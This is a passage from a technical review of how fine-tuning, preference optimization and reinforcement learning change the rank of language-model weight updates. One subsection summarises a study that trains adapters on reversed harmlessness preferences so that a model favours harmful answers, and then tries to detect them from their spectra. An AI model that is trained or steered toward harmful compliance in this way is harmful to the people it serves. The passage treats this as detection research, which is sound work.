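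*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Depending on the type of matrix, the general model's values average 63% to 73% of the mathematics model's, so specialist training made the weights roughly 1.4 times as large. Growth alone would give an update 40% as large as the starting weights. The measured update for the mathematics model is 156%, so the weights must also have changed direction, leaving a cosine similarity with the starting weights of about 0.2. That agrees with the low end of the range that Altaf measured for specialists.

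He and Cao class the two models as differently pretrained and contrast the pair with post-training. On that view, the specialist updates are more like further pretraining than fine-tuning. Their stable ranks of 0.19 to 0.20 are also close to the 0.178 of the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B weights. This would make sense if an update as large as the weights starts to resemble them, but nobody has tested this explanation.

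### Larger models and more families

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) surveys twelve training chains from eight model families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A chain is a base model and the checkpoints that developers trained from it in sequence. Many of the fine-tuned models come from research groups outside the company that made the base model. The survey mainly examines where updates lie relative to the pretrained directions, but it also gives the stable rank of every update.

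Those stable ranks are hard to interpret because they were published without the stable rank of noise for comparison. For an m × n matrix, that value is mn / (√m + √n)², which can be calculated because the matrix shapes are public. For Qwen3-8B the calculation goes as follows.

1. The q and o matrices are 4096 × 4096, which gives 1,024 each.
2. The k and v matrices are 1024 × 4096, which gives about 455 each.
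3. The three MLP matrices have sides of 12,288 and 4,096, which gives about 1,646 each.
4. The average over the seven matrices is about 1,130.

Dividing each value by the matrix's maximum rank before averaging gives 0.371, close to the 0.373 that Altaf measured on random matrices for the same model. The next table applies the formula to ten updates from base model to SFT checkpoint, ordered by size. The last two columns are calculated here from the matrix shapes, on the assumption that the published stable ranks are plain averages over matrices.

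| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Update size | Stable rank | Noise | Noise ÷ update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLHFlow SFT | 0.6% | 10.7 | 1,080 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT mixture | 1.9% | 63.7 | 1,170 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Eurus-2 SFT | 2.4% | 59.5 | 1,080 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Instruct | 3.0% | 64.4 | 1,260 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT beta | 3.8% | 19.7 | 1,170 | 59 |
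| OLMo 2 7B | SFT | 7.3% | 156.4 | 1,260 | 8 |
| MiMo-7B | SFT | 18.9% | 382.1 | 1,100 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 19.2% | 82.3 | 480 | 6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Think SFT | 24.8% | 200.4 | 1,260 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Klear-Reasoner SFT | 29.0% | 277.5 | 1,130 | 4 |

Some of these checkpoints are intermediate, because several chains continue with preference optimization or reinforcement learning. But the later stages hardly change the total update. For OLMo 2 7B, its stable rank is 156.4 after SFT and 157.0 for the final instruct model.

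All ten updates have stable ranks well below that of noise, as in Altaf's survey, but the range is much wider here. The five updates smaller than 4% of the weights are 18 to 100 times below noise, while the five larger than 7% are only 3 to 8 times below. Rounding probably doesn't cause this pattern, because it mostly adds weak directions, which raise the stable rank of a small update. Altaf's specialists fit the pattern, since their updates are very large and only about twice as concentrated as noise. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, though. The instruct updates of SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B are almost the same size relative to their weights, at 7.6% and 7.8%, but the first is 9.1 times below noise and the second is 1.6 times below.

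### A probable mismatch at 14 billion parameters

The table omits the largest model in the survey by Qi and colleagues because its starting checkpoint is uncertain. The survey lists two UniReason models, one trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, as fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. Alibaba uses that name for its chat model and calls the pretrained one Qwen3-14B-Base.

The two measured UniReason updates are also odd in size and direction. The SFT update is 8.4% of the size of the weights and the RL update is 8.25%, whereas the survey's four direct RL runs on mathematics models and MiMo changed their base weights by 0.5% or less. After the part of each update that only rescales pretrained directions is removed, the two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98 within the pretrained frame, while other pairs of independently trained updates reach at most 0.15.

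Qi and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL produce the same update when data and compute match. A mismatched starting point would explain the numbers equally well. If both models started from one of Alibaba's two checkpoints but Qi and colleagues subtracted the other, each difference would consist mostly of the same base-to-chat update, and the two would look almost identical. Altaf's base-to-chat update for Qwen3-8B is also 8.4% of the size of the weights, which supports this explanation. Another RL model in the survey, a web-research agent that Qi and colleagues list as a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B-Base, supports it too, because its update is 8.1%, far larger than those of the other direct RL runs.

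Altaf's cosine check would not show which Qwen3-14B checkpoint the UniReason models were trained from, because a base model and its chat version have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. A better test would measure the distance from the UniReason models to both checkpoints, since the true parent should be much closer. Until someone does this, the UniReason results are weak evidence about 14B models, and reliable measurements exist only for models up to 8B.

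### Official Llama releases and mixture-of-experts models

The Llama update in the table is an outside group's fine-tune, not Meta's own chat model. He and Cao examined the official instruct release of Llama-3.1-8B, along with Qwen2.5-14B, but they compared the singular values of the full weight matrix before and after training and did not measure the spectrum of the update. Altaf reports that Wu and colleagues, in *Timber* (2025), also measured full weight matrices for the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 releases.

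Comparing the singular values of W before and after training gives a minimum size for the update. By a theorem of Leon Mirsky, the sum of the squared differences between two matrices' singular values, taken in order, is at most the squared size of the difference between the matrices. In the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, the leading singular values are about 0.90 times those of the base model, so the updates are at least about 10% of the size of the weights. The factor is about 0.996 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.999 for Qwen2.5-14B, which gives minimums of 0.4% and 0.1%. The true updates may be much larger, because training can rotate the singular directions without changing the singular values. These minimums give no information about the rank of the update.

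Altaf, Qi and colleagues, and He and Cao measured no models above 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models replace each layer's single MLP with many separate ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Experts therefore receive unequal amounts of fine-tuning data, and those that receive few tokens might have much smaller updates. If the link between update size and concentration holds for experts, those in the same layer could have very different stable ranks, which an average would hide.

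### What might explain the family differences

The releases differ from each other far more than Altaf's repeated SFT runs differ by chance, and dividing by noise corrects for the shapes of the matrices. That leaves the base model and the training recipe as possible explanations, and a few comparisons hold one of them fixed.

Altaf ran SFT on Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M with the same instruction dataset and optimizer settings, yet the Qwen update had about four times the stable rank of the SmolLM2 update. The noise values for the two models are much closer, so most of this difference comes from the pretrained weights and model design. Stable rank also differs between updates made to the same base model with different recipes. Alibaba's instruct update to Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, against 0.097 for Altaf's. In the survey by Qi and colleagues, two research groups' SFT updates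 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both trained on mathematics, have stable ranks of 10.7 and 59.5.

Either factor can therefore change the stable rank three- to sixfold, about as much as the difference between most families in the tables. This also makes the family name a poor predictor of stable rank. The stable ranks of Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 instruct updates differ by a factor of 5.5, a larger gap than the one between the Qwen3-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B updates.

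Separating the effects of data, number of steps, learning rate and other settings would require full training recipes, which developers mostly do not publish. Some of these settings can shape an update without teaching the model anything. Weight decay, for example, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each optimizer step. Over a long run, it could contribute to a uniform shrinkage like the factor of 0.90 in the Qwen2.5-Math instruct models. If shrinkage were the only change, the update would be −0.1 times W, and its spectrum would have exactly the same shape as that of the pretrained weights. He and Cao interpret the shrinkage as a change in the model's temperature, meaning how sharply its attention and output probabilities concentrate on a few options, and do not attribute it to weight decay.

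Altaf uses the released models to test the rank measures, not any claim about alignment. The exception is OLMo 2, whose developers published the post-training data. Almost all of its change from base to chat happens during SFT.

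## Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning compared

Released models differ in size, data and training length as well as training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method. The published stages of OLMo 2 1B allow a closer comparison because each stage continues from the previous one.

### The three stages of OLMo 2 1B

Altaf measured each stage against the checkpoint it started from. Noise of the same shape as the weight change has a threshold count of 0.993 and a stable rank of 0.336.

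| Stage | Update size relative to weights | Entries exactly zero | Threshold count | Directions above rounding floor | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.939 | not computed | 0.080 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.908 | 13% | 0.012 |
| DPO to RL | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.922 | 3% | 0.013 |

Nearly all of the weight change happens during SFT. Energy grows with the square of size, so the DPO and RL updates each have less than 0.2% of the energy of the SFT update. The total update from base to final model matches the SFT update in size and stable rank to within 0.001, so measuring only the total update of this model in effect measures SFT.

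By stable rank, the DPO and RL updates look six to seven times more concentrated than the SFT update. This is weak evidence of a difference between methods, because most directions in the DPO and RL updates are below the rounding floor. These two updates are also tiny, and the smallest SFT updates in the survey by Qi and colleagues were the most concentrated, so an SFT update of 0.4% might have had a similar spectrum.

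### Instruction data against other text

SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so any distinctive effect of instruction tuning would have to come from the data or from computing the loss only on answer tokens. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning two base models on instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python files, and Wikipedia articles with the words of each document shuffled, using the same optimizer settings and number of tokens for each. The table gives the stable rank of each update as a fraction of the maximum.

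| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, with as many steps as SFT | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, instruction tuning is indistinguishable from training on Wikipedia or on the same amount of code. The differences between the three are below 0.005, and their 95% intervals include zero. On SmolLM2 the differences are real, since a second seed changed each value by at most 0.0003, but instruction tuning falls between training on Wikipedia and training on code.

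The runs are not perfectly matched. Python files are long, so the code runs took only about 700 optimizer steps on the same number of tokens, compared with about 1,850 for SFT. The extra code runs, which match SFT's step count, used 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens, and their updates were further from SFT's. The SFT runs also learned from fewer tokens than the others, because their loss covered only the answers.

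Training on shuffled text, which contains little information beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update in both models. A single direction accounted for 9% of the update's energy in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. A concentrated update therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned something specific. Altaf tested whether the shuffled-text updates mainly push the output toward frequent words, but the SFT and code updates showed the same tendency in late layers, so the result remains unexplained.

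Two updates with similar spectra can still use different directions. To compare directions, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and calculated

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / 16,

where the columns of U_A and U_B are those directions and the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.02 to 0.04 for random ones. Runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 on SmolLM2. Runs on different kinds of data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22 and 0.12 to 0.13. The training data therefore affects an update's directions more than its spectrum.

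### DPO with real and swapped labels

For preference training, Altaf started from the fine-tuned Qwen model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them.

| | DPO | DPO, second seed | DPO, half the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| Size of update (Frobenius norm) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
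| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Overlap with the DPO run | – | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The real runs learned something about which answers people prefer, while the control stayed at chance. But the control's update is the same size, has nearly the same stable rank, and overlaps with the first DPO run's update about as much as the repeat run's update does.

The DPO loss determines what the control removes. For one pair of answers, the loss is −ln σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant (0.1 in these runs), and m measures how much more strongly the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the frozen starting model does.

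1. At the start of training m = 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and its gradient is −(β/2)∇m.
2. Swapping the labels replaces m with −m, which reverses the gradient of that pair.
3. Any push that all the pairs have in common, such as toward more helpful answers, now cancels between the swapped and unswapped halves.
4. The pushes specific to each pair remain. In the swapped half they have the opposite sign but lie along the same directions.

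The control removes the net preference but keeps the prompts, the answers, the loss function, the learning rate, the number of steps and the correct labels on half of the pairs. Neither the rank measures nor the overlap depends on the sign of an update, because a matrix and its negative have the same singular values and the same singular subspaces. If most of each update came from changes specific to individual pairs, the control would produce much the same spectrum and leading subspace while teaching the model no preference. The results fit this account. They indicate that neither measurement can detect whether preference learning succeeded, but they do not show that the two updates have the same effect on the model.

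The preference signal was also modest. The average training losses of the two real DPO runs were 0.69 and 0.70, no better than the starting value of 0.693. The accuracy figures rest on about 190 held-out pairs, so each is uncertain by about seven points either way. Stronger preference training might have a clearer effect. Altaf ran this test on one small model and limits the conclusion to the strength of learning reached in these runs.

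The DPO update has about half the stable rank of the SFT update to the same model (0.053 against 0.097). The method could explain this gap, but the DPO run also used a quarter of the learning rate and a third as many steps, and its update was about an eighth of the size. Because no run changes only the method, its effect can't be isolated.

### Identifying the training objective from an adapter

Averaging over all the matrices in a model could hide differences between objectives in individual layers. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) looked for such differences in 38 rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

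- Ten adapters came from SFT on the preferred answers in a public set of human preferences, and served as the healthy group.
- Eight came from DPO with reversed harmlessness preferences, so that the model learned to prefer the more harmful answer.
- Six came from DPO with reversed helpfulness preferences.
- Ten came from activation steering, which involved no training. Paul computed differences between the model's internal activations on contrasting prompts and wrote them directly into the adapter.
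- Four were left over from a pilot study.

Paul described each adapter by the size of its update in every matrix, the shape of the spectrum (including stable rank and eRank), and the cosine similarity between its leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these features separated every pair of groups perfectly on held-out adapters, with an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) of 1.00 each time. Adapters trained toward harmful answers also behaved differently, complying with 26.6% of harmful requests, against 11.2% for the healthy ones.

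Rank contributed little to distinguishing the adapters. In the classifier, the direction features had ten times the average weight of the shape features. In the pilot, the adapters' average size, stable rank and effective rank after 600 steps of DPO were within 4% of the healthy group's, although behavior differed most at that point. It is unclear whether the shape features alone could identify the objective. In a preliminary test on six adapters, they separated the two DPO objectives perfectly, but Paul elsewhere cites the same test as evidence that size and shape cannot separate them.

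Altaf's controls suggest that the classifier may be recognizing the training data. Even ordinary text from different sources produces updates with different leading directions, and each of Paul's DPO objectives used one set of 200 examples and one random seed. With eight examples per step, the longest runs went through those examples 80 times. The adapters within a group differ mostly in training length, so they are more like snapshots of one run than independent samples. The comparison between healthy and harmful adapters is also a comparison between SFT and DPO, and no DPO adapters were trained on correctly labeled preferences. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the training method.

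The test sets were very small. The hardest comparison, between the two DPO objectives, had five test adapters. If three came from one objective and two from the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

Paul also tried the DPO-trained classifier on the steering adapters, and it scored all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. That failure is hard to interpret because the steered models produced only incoherent text. A better test of the main claim would be to train several adapters per objective on different examples and add DPO runs with half the labels swapped. If the classifier still grouped the adapters by objective, the spectra and directions would have to contain information about what the model learned.

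### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

Studies of reinforcement learning have mostly counted how many weights change instead of measuring the rank of the change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In ten pairs, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% in supervised fine-tuning. For four of the pairs, the paper also reports the average rank of the update as a share of the maximum possible rank.

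| Method | Model | Weights unchanged | Rank of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| KTO | Llama-3 8B | 81.2% | 99.2% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 99.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| PPO | Mistral-7B (mathematics) | 80.8% | not given |

The paper uses "RL" broadly. The term includes DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of judged answers, as well as PRIME, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which score answers the model generates during training.

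A weight change can be sparse and still have nearly full rank, because sparsity depends on the number of changed entries and rank on the number of independent directions. A 4096 × 4096 identity matrix has full rank although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero, while a rank-one matrix uvᵀ usually has no zero entries. If training changed 5% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix at scattered positions, each row would contain about 205 changed entries, far more than full rank requires. Sparse changes would lower the rank only if they were confined to a few rows or columns. Scattered changes would therefore produce the figures of 99.2% to 99.8% anyway.

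The rank counts from Mukherjee and colleagues also do not distinguish RL from other training. They report no rank for SFT updates or for noise, and they do not state their cutoff. Altaf's counts for instruct releases are 96% to 99% of full rank at a cutoff of 1%. The usual software default for 32-bit numbers would be far more lenient, near 0.05% of the largest singular value for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Almost any update would appear to have full rank at that cutoff.

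Training only the weights that change is enough to reproduce the training result. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. With freezing, the average test score was 41.9 for DPO and 72.2 for PRIME, compared with 40.3 and 69.8 for ordinary training. Within their tolerance, 94.0% of the weights in the DPO run and 90.5% in the PRIME run ended at the same values as in the original runs.

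In the same study, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would already write, and their results suggest that the training method is not the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO without the usual preceding SFT stage left only 7% to 8% unchanged. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model barely affected a GRPO run, which left 68.8% unchanged without the penalty and 69.8% with it. On this account, RL looks different from SFT largely because its training text comes from the model.

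### Sparsity and bf16 storage

All the models in that comparison use bf16 weights, so rounding away small steps may account for some of the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* traces the effect to the low learning rates of RL. About 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but the optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. The learning rate in those runs was 0.000003, too small for one step to change any bf16 weight larger than about 0.0008. Developers can't simply raise it, because GRPO training became unstable above about 0.000005.

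The number format strongly affects the count of changed weights. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a study of how to send weight changes between machines, 0.61% of the weights changed between synchronizations in bf16 and 2.43% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. There was little sparsity in fp32. In a more direct test in *The Path Not Taken*, raising the learning rate so that more steps exceeded the rounding threshold removed most of the apparent sparsity.

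Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Near 0.0015, neighboring bf16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight of that size could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* replaces this fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight, which amounts to testing for exact equality. By that measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The gap is still large, although RL's weight changes look less sparse than in the earlier count.

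*The Path Not Taken* nonetheless argues that rounding amplifies the sparsity but does not fully cause it. Because small steps accumulate in the fp32 master copy, a weight that never changes in bf16 must have moved little overall during the run. Five RL runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, also changed many of the same weights. In one layer the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. But small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily in every run, so some of the overlap could come from rounding.

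Rounding also casts doubt on the rank figures, because erasing entries can raise the rank of an update. Even a rank-1 matrix generally has high rank once rounding erases most of its entries in an irregular pattern, so a sparse, nearly full-rank difference between two bf16 checkpoints is compatible with a true update of almost any rank. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters can match full training in some RL tasks, but that does not show that unconstrained RL finds a low-rank update.

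### PPO and human feedback

The original form of RLHF, which uses PPO, is the method most closely associated with chat models but also the one with the least evidence about rank. Nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of the rank of its weight changes.

Existing work covers related cases. Mukherjee and colleagues report the sparsity of the weight changes in one PPO model trained for mathematics, but not their rank. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging RL models, tracks the sparsity and accuracy of PPO checkpoints during training and finds that RL changes fewer bf16 weights than SFT, regardless of the RL algorithm. The models that *The Path Not Taken* labels RLHF were trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, without a reward model.

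Qi and colleagues surveyed twelve training chains whose methods include PPO. SFT updates were often larger than RL updates, and an RL update was nearly perpendicular to the SFT update before it, as judged by how each recombined the pretrained directions. They saw no other clear differences between algorithms in the weights. Because the chains also differ in base model, data and training length, a modest effect of the algorithm could easily go unnoticed.

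Altaf ran no RL experiments, so reinforcement learning has no counterpart to the swapped-label control. A researcher could build one by training a model with PPO twice from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, once with the real reward model and once with its scores shuffled among the answers. With the weights in fp32 and the learning rate and number of steps the same in both runs, any difference in rank between the two updates would come from the reward signal and its effect on the answers the model generates.

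## How the rank of an update grows with data and training length

Training length confounded most of the comparisons between training methods, and developers train their released models for much longer than Altaf trained the small ones. Interpreting a rank correctly therefore requires knowing how it changes when the same method is used for longer or on more data.

### How training steps add up

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank one. The layer computes h = Wx, and backpropagation produces an error vector δ, which gives the change in the loss per unit change in each entry of h. The gradient is then

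G = δxᵀ,

with entries δᵢxⱼ, the form that *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) uses. The gradient for a batch is the sum of one such matrix per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens.

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient from the weights, so the update after t steps is a weighted sum of t gradients. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) derives that if each batch's gradient is a sum of B rank-one matrices, the update has rank at most tB. Momentum doesn't change this limit, because it only combines the same gradients in different proportions.

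The limit hardly constrains rank in alignment training. Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged about 2,850 tokens per step, and no matrix in that model can have a rank above 896, so a single step could reach full rank. Longer training can only change how evenly the energy is spread across directions.

The rank of an update depends on how closely the gradients from different training steps align. Suppose each of 100 steps moves the weights one unit forward or backward along the same direction. The total is 100 units if every step has the same sign, but typically about 10 if the signs are random, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. A pattern common to all the training examples, such as an answer format, therefore builds up a few strong directions, while gradients specific to single examples build up many weak ones. As training continues, the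 rank should fall while the common pattern dominates, and it may rise once the model has learned that pattern and its gradient fades.

Altaf cites Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), who found that gradient descent happens mostly in a small subspace, and Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that the gradients of linear layers have approximately low rank. A sum of such gradients could also have a few dominant directions, but Altaf did not test this.

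### The effect of Adam

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales every entry of the gradient separately. Adam keeps a running average M of the gradients and a running average V of their squared entries. Each step is proportional to

M ⊙ 1/(√V + ε),

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rank of an entrywise product can be as large as the product of the two ranks. *Bi-Phase Training* uses this rule to bound the rank of an Adam step, but gives no figure for the second factor, because entrywise square roots can turn a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one.

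Adam's first step can have a much higher rank than the gradient. At that point M and √V have the same entries apart from their signs, so the step is close to a matrix of +1s and −1s that gives the sign of each gradient entry. For one token, the signs of δᵢxⱼ still form a rank-one matrix, but for two tokens the sign matrix can have full rank. For example, an n × n gradient with entry i − j − ½ in row i and column j is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one that depends only on the row and one that depends only on the column. Its sign matrix has +1 below the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, and has full rank for every n.

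The soft measures barely change. For large n, the stable rank rises only from 2 to about 2.5, because the singular values of the sign matrix fall off quickly. In this example, Adam adds a long tail of weak directions and barely changes the strong ones. Altaf's updates have the same general shape, but all of those runs used a version of Adam, so we can't tell from them how much of the tail comes from the optimizer.

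### Growth in size and growth in rank

An update usually gets larger as training continues, and some measures of rank rise with size alone. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of pretraining, tracks several properties of the weight change between consecutive checkpoints, including the number of singular values above 0.1 and the stable rank. If an update doubles in size, that number can rise, but the stable rank does not change. Measuring only the changes between consecutive checkpoints can also hide growth in the total rank. For example, if every interval adds one new direction, each change has rank one while the total rank keeps rising.

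Altaf's code runs allow a cleaner comparison because they include two training lengths with the same optimizer settings. The table gives stable rank as a fraction of the maximum rank, and the last column gives the same measurement after removing the strongest direction from every matrix.

| Model | Steps | Size of update (Frobenius norm) | Stable rank | Without the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
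| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 680 | 6.3 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,820 | 10.1 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 720 | 8.8 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 1,800 | 14.6 | 0.042 | 0.060 |

The longer runs took 2.7 and 2.5 times as many steps, but their updates were only 1.6 and 1.7 times as large. That is close to the square root of the increase in steps, as expected if most steps moved the weights in different directions. The same rule roughly predicts the size of the DPO update on Qwen from the size of the SFT update, which was 10.4. DPO used a quarter of the learning rate and 570 steps instead of 1,840, so the rule gives 10.4 × ¼ × √(570/1,840), or about 1.4, and the measured size was 1.37. The rule is only approximate, since it predicts 10.6 for the Wikipedia run and the measured size was 12.1. Still, the small size of the DPO update probably reflects the training settings more than anything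 about training on preferences.

Stable rank rose by 21% on Qwen and 24% on SmolLM2, far more than it varied between seeds in the shorter runs, although Altaf did not repeat the longer ones. The updates were still 3.8 times more concentrated than noise on Qwen and 8.4 times on SmolLM2. The leading directions were fairly stable. The 16 strongest output directions of the short and long runs overlapped by 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2, compared with 0.26 and 0.34 for two short runs with different seeds.

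These runs can't separate the effect of data from the effect of training length, because the longer runs also used more code. Separating them would take one run that repeats a small dataset many times and another, equally long, that never repeats an example.

### Editing one fact or ten

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a transformer with 31 million weights from scratch on made-up facts, which let them control the content of the training data. Each fact linked a subject to an object through one of six relationships. With 120,000 subjects, the model answered about 95% of the facts correctly. They then fine-tuned it to change some of these facts and counted how many directions, out of a possible 256, were needed to capture 95% of the update to each matrix.

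Changing a single fact gave updates with a rank under 40. These updates were concentrated, since a random 256 × 256 matrix would need about 156 directions to hold 95% of its energy. The rank was much higher after changing ten facts, whether all ten received the same new object or each received a different one. It was also much higher after making the model forget a relationship by training it to give the same object for every subject.

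Each new fact may need its own directions, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding facts. The training set for ten facts combined ten single-fact sets, each with 250 copies of the changed fact and about 625 other examples. Full fine-tuning made one pass over the data, so ten facts also meant ten times as much training. Iofinova and Alistarh also chose the learning rate separately for each experiment.

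The adapter results suggest that much of the extra rank was unnecessary. A rank-32 adapter could give ten facts the same new object while preserving most of the model's other knowledge, although full fine-tuning produced a far higher rank for the same edit. Ten different objects required an adapter rank of at least 64, so more varied changes did need more directions. In full fine-tuning, training only some of the six layers lowered the rank of the larger updates, sometimes tenfold, and the edits could still succeed. Iofinova and Alistarh suspect that training more layers lets the model overfit slightly to the unrelated examples mixed into the training data. If so, part of the growth in rank comes from fitting incidental details of that data.

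### Billions of tokens of code

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) report the longest series of measurements in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They continued pretraining a language model on code and saved eight checkpoints between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens. They measured the rank of each update as the number of directions needed to hold 90% of its energy, and found that it grew with more data. At the first checkpoint, the rank was already 10 to 100 times larger than typical adapter ranks. Thinking Machines' finding that small adapters run out of capacity on large datasets fits this trend.

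That first checkpoint had seen nearly fifty times as many tokens as Altaf's whole SFT run, so the series starts far beyond the scale of a small alignment dataset. The measure also has little room to grow. Biderman and colleagues report that the base weights need about 2,000 of 4,096 directions to hold 90% of their energy, and that the updates have a similar spectrum. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a square random matrix needs about 51% of its directions, which is almost the same share. An update can therefore match a random matrix on this measure and still have a few directions far stronger than noise would produce.

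Rank may also grow quickly at first and then slow down. *InRank* (2023) describes an algorithm that trains models from scratch and raises the rank of the cumulative update during training. It reports that most of the increase in GPT models happens early, but its plots cover only the first 5% of training, and the algorithm itself determines when the rank increases. Models trained from random weights also have more to learn than a pretrained model that developers fine-tune into an assistant.

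### Instruction and preference data

For instruction tuning, the evidence comes only from finished models. Qi and colleagues did not compare their stable ranks with noise, but their larger SFT updates are closer than their smaller ones to the noise values calculated earlier from the matrix shapes. This is consistent with stable rank rising during training, although the models also differ in base weights, data and learning rate. Altaf trained on instruction examples for only one length, so those runs can't show whether rank rises with training length as it did in the code runs.

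Only one published study tracks the rank of updates over the course of preference training. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B with synthetic preferences and computed the eRank of every update at several checkpoints. The median eRank across matrices was 43.6 at step 31, 41.5 at step 93, 42.6 at step 217 and 42.0 at step 837.

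They describe this as early concentration followed by a partial rebound. But the eRank varied by only about two directions out of a possible 64, in a single run, so it is safer to call it flat. Meanwhile, the update grew much larger. Its three largest singular values rose from about 0.0014, 0.0012 and 0.0007 at step 31, when the rest were near 0.0001, to 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059 by step 837.

If the other 61 singular values had stayed near 0.0001, the eRank at step 837 would have been about 7. It stayed at 42, so these weak directions must have grown roughly tenfold too, assuming that the quoted values are typical of the matrices behind the median. Most of the change during this run was therefore in the size of the update, although the strongest direction also went from 1.2 to 2.5 times the strength of the second. The stable rank probably fell as a result, while it rose in Altaf's code runs.

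Zhang and colleagues propose that directions shared across prompts and preference pairs accumulate into the strong part of the spectrum, while directions that matter only for some examples stay weak. This mechanism, the same as the repeated pushes above, would explain a falling stable rank if the synthetic tasks were repetitive. Zhang and colleagues also compared early and final spectra in twelve settings, covering models of up to eight billion weights and both DPO and the RL method GRPO. In every setting, the leading directions became more prominent and a visible tail remained.

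The adapters capped every update at rank 64, so the series cannot show whether preference training would keep adding directions under full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary the amount of preference data. Perin and colleagues ran DPO safety training on 22,500 to 65,600 examples, but that is only a threefold range, compared with eightyfold in the code series.

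## Where the changes lie: layers, module types and pretrained directions

A single rank for a whole model averages over dozens or hundreds of matrices whose updates differ greatly in rank. In Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update to the v matrices has almost eight times the stable rank of the update to the q matrices.

### Module types

The table gives stable ranks as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over layers.

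| Matrix | Qwen SFT update | Noise | Noise ÷ update | SmolLM2 SFT update | Noise | Noise ÷ update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.032 | 0.252 | 7.9 | 0.017 | 0.251 | 15 |
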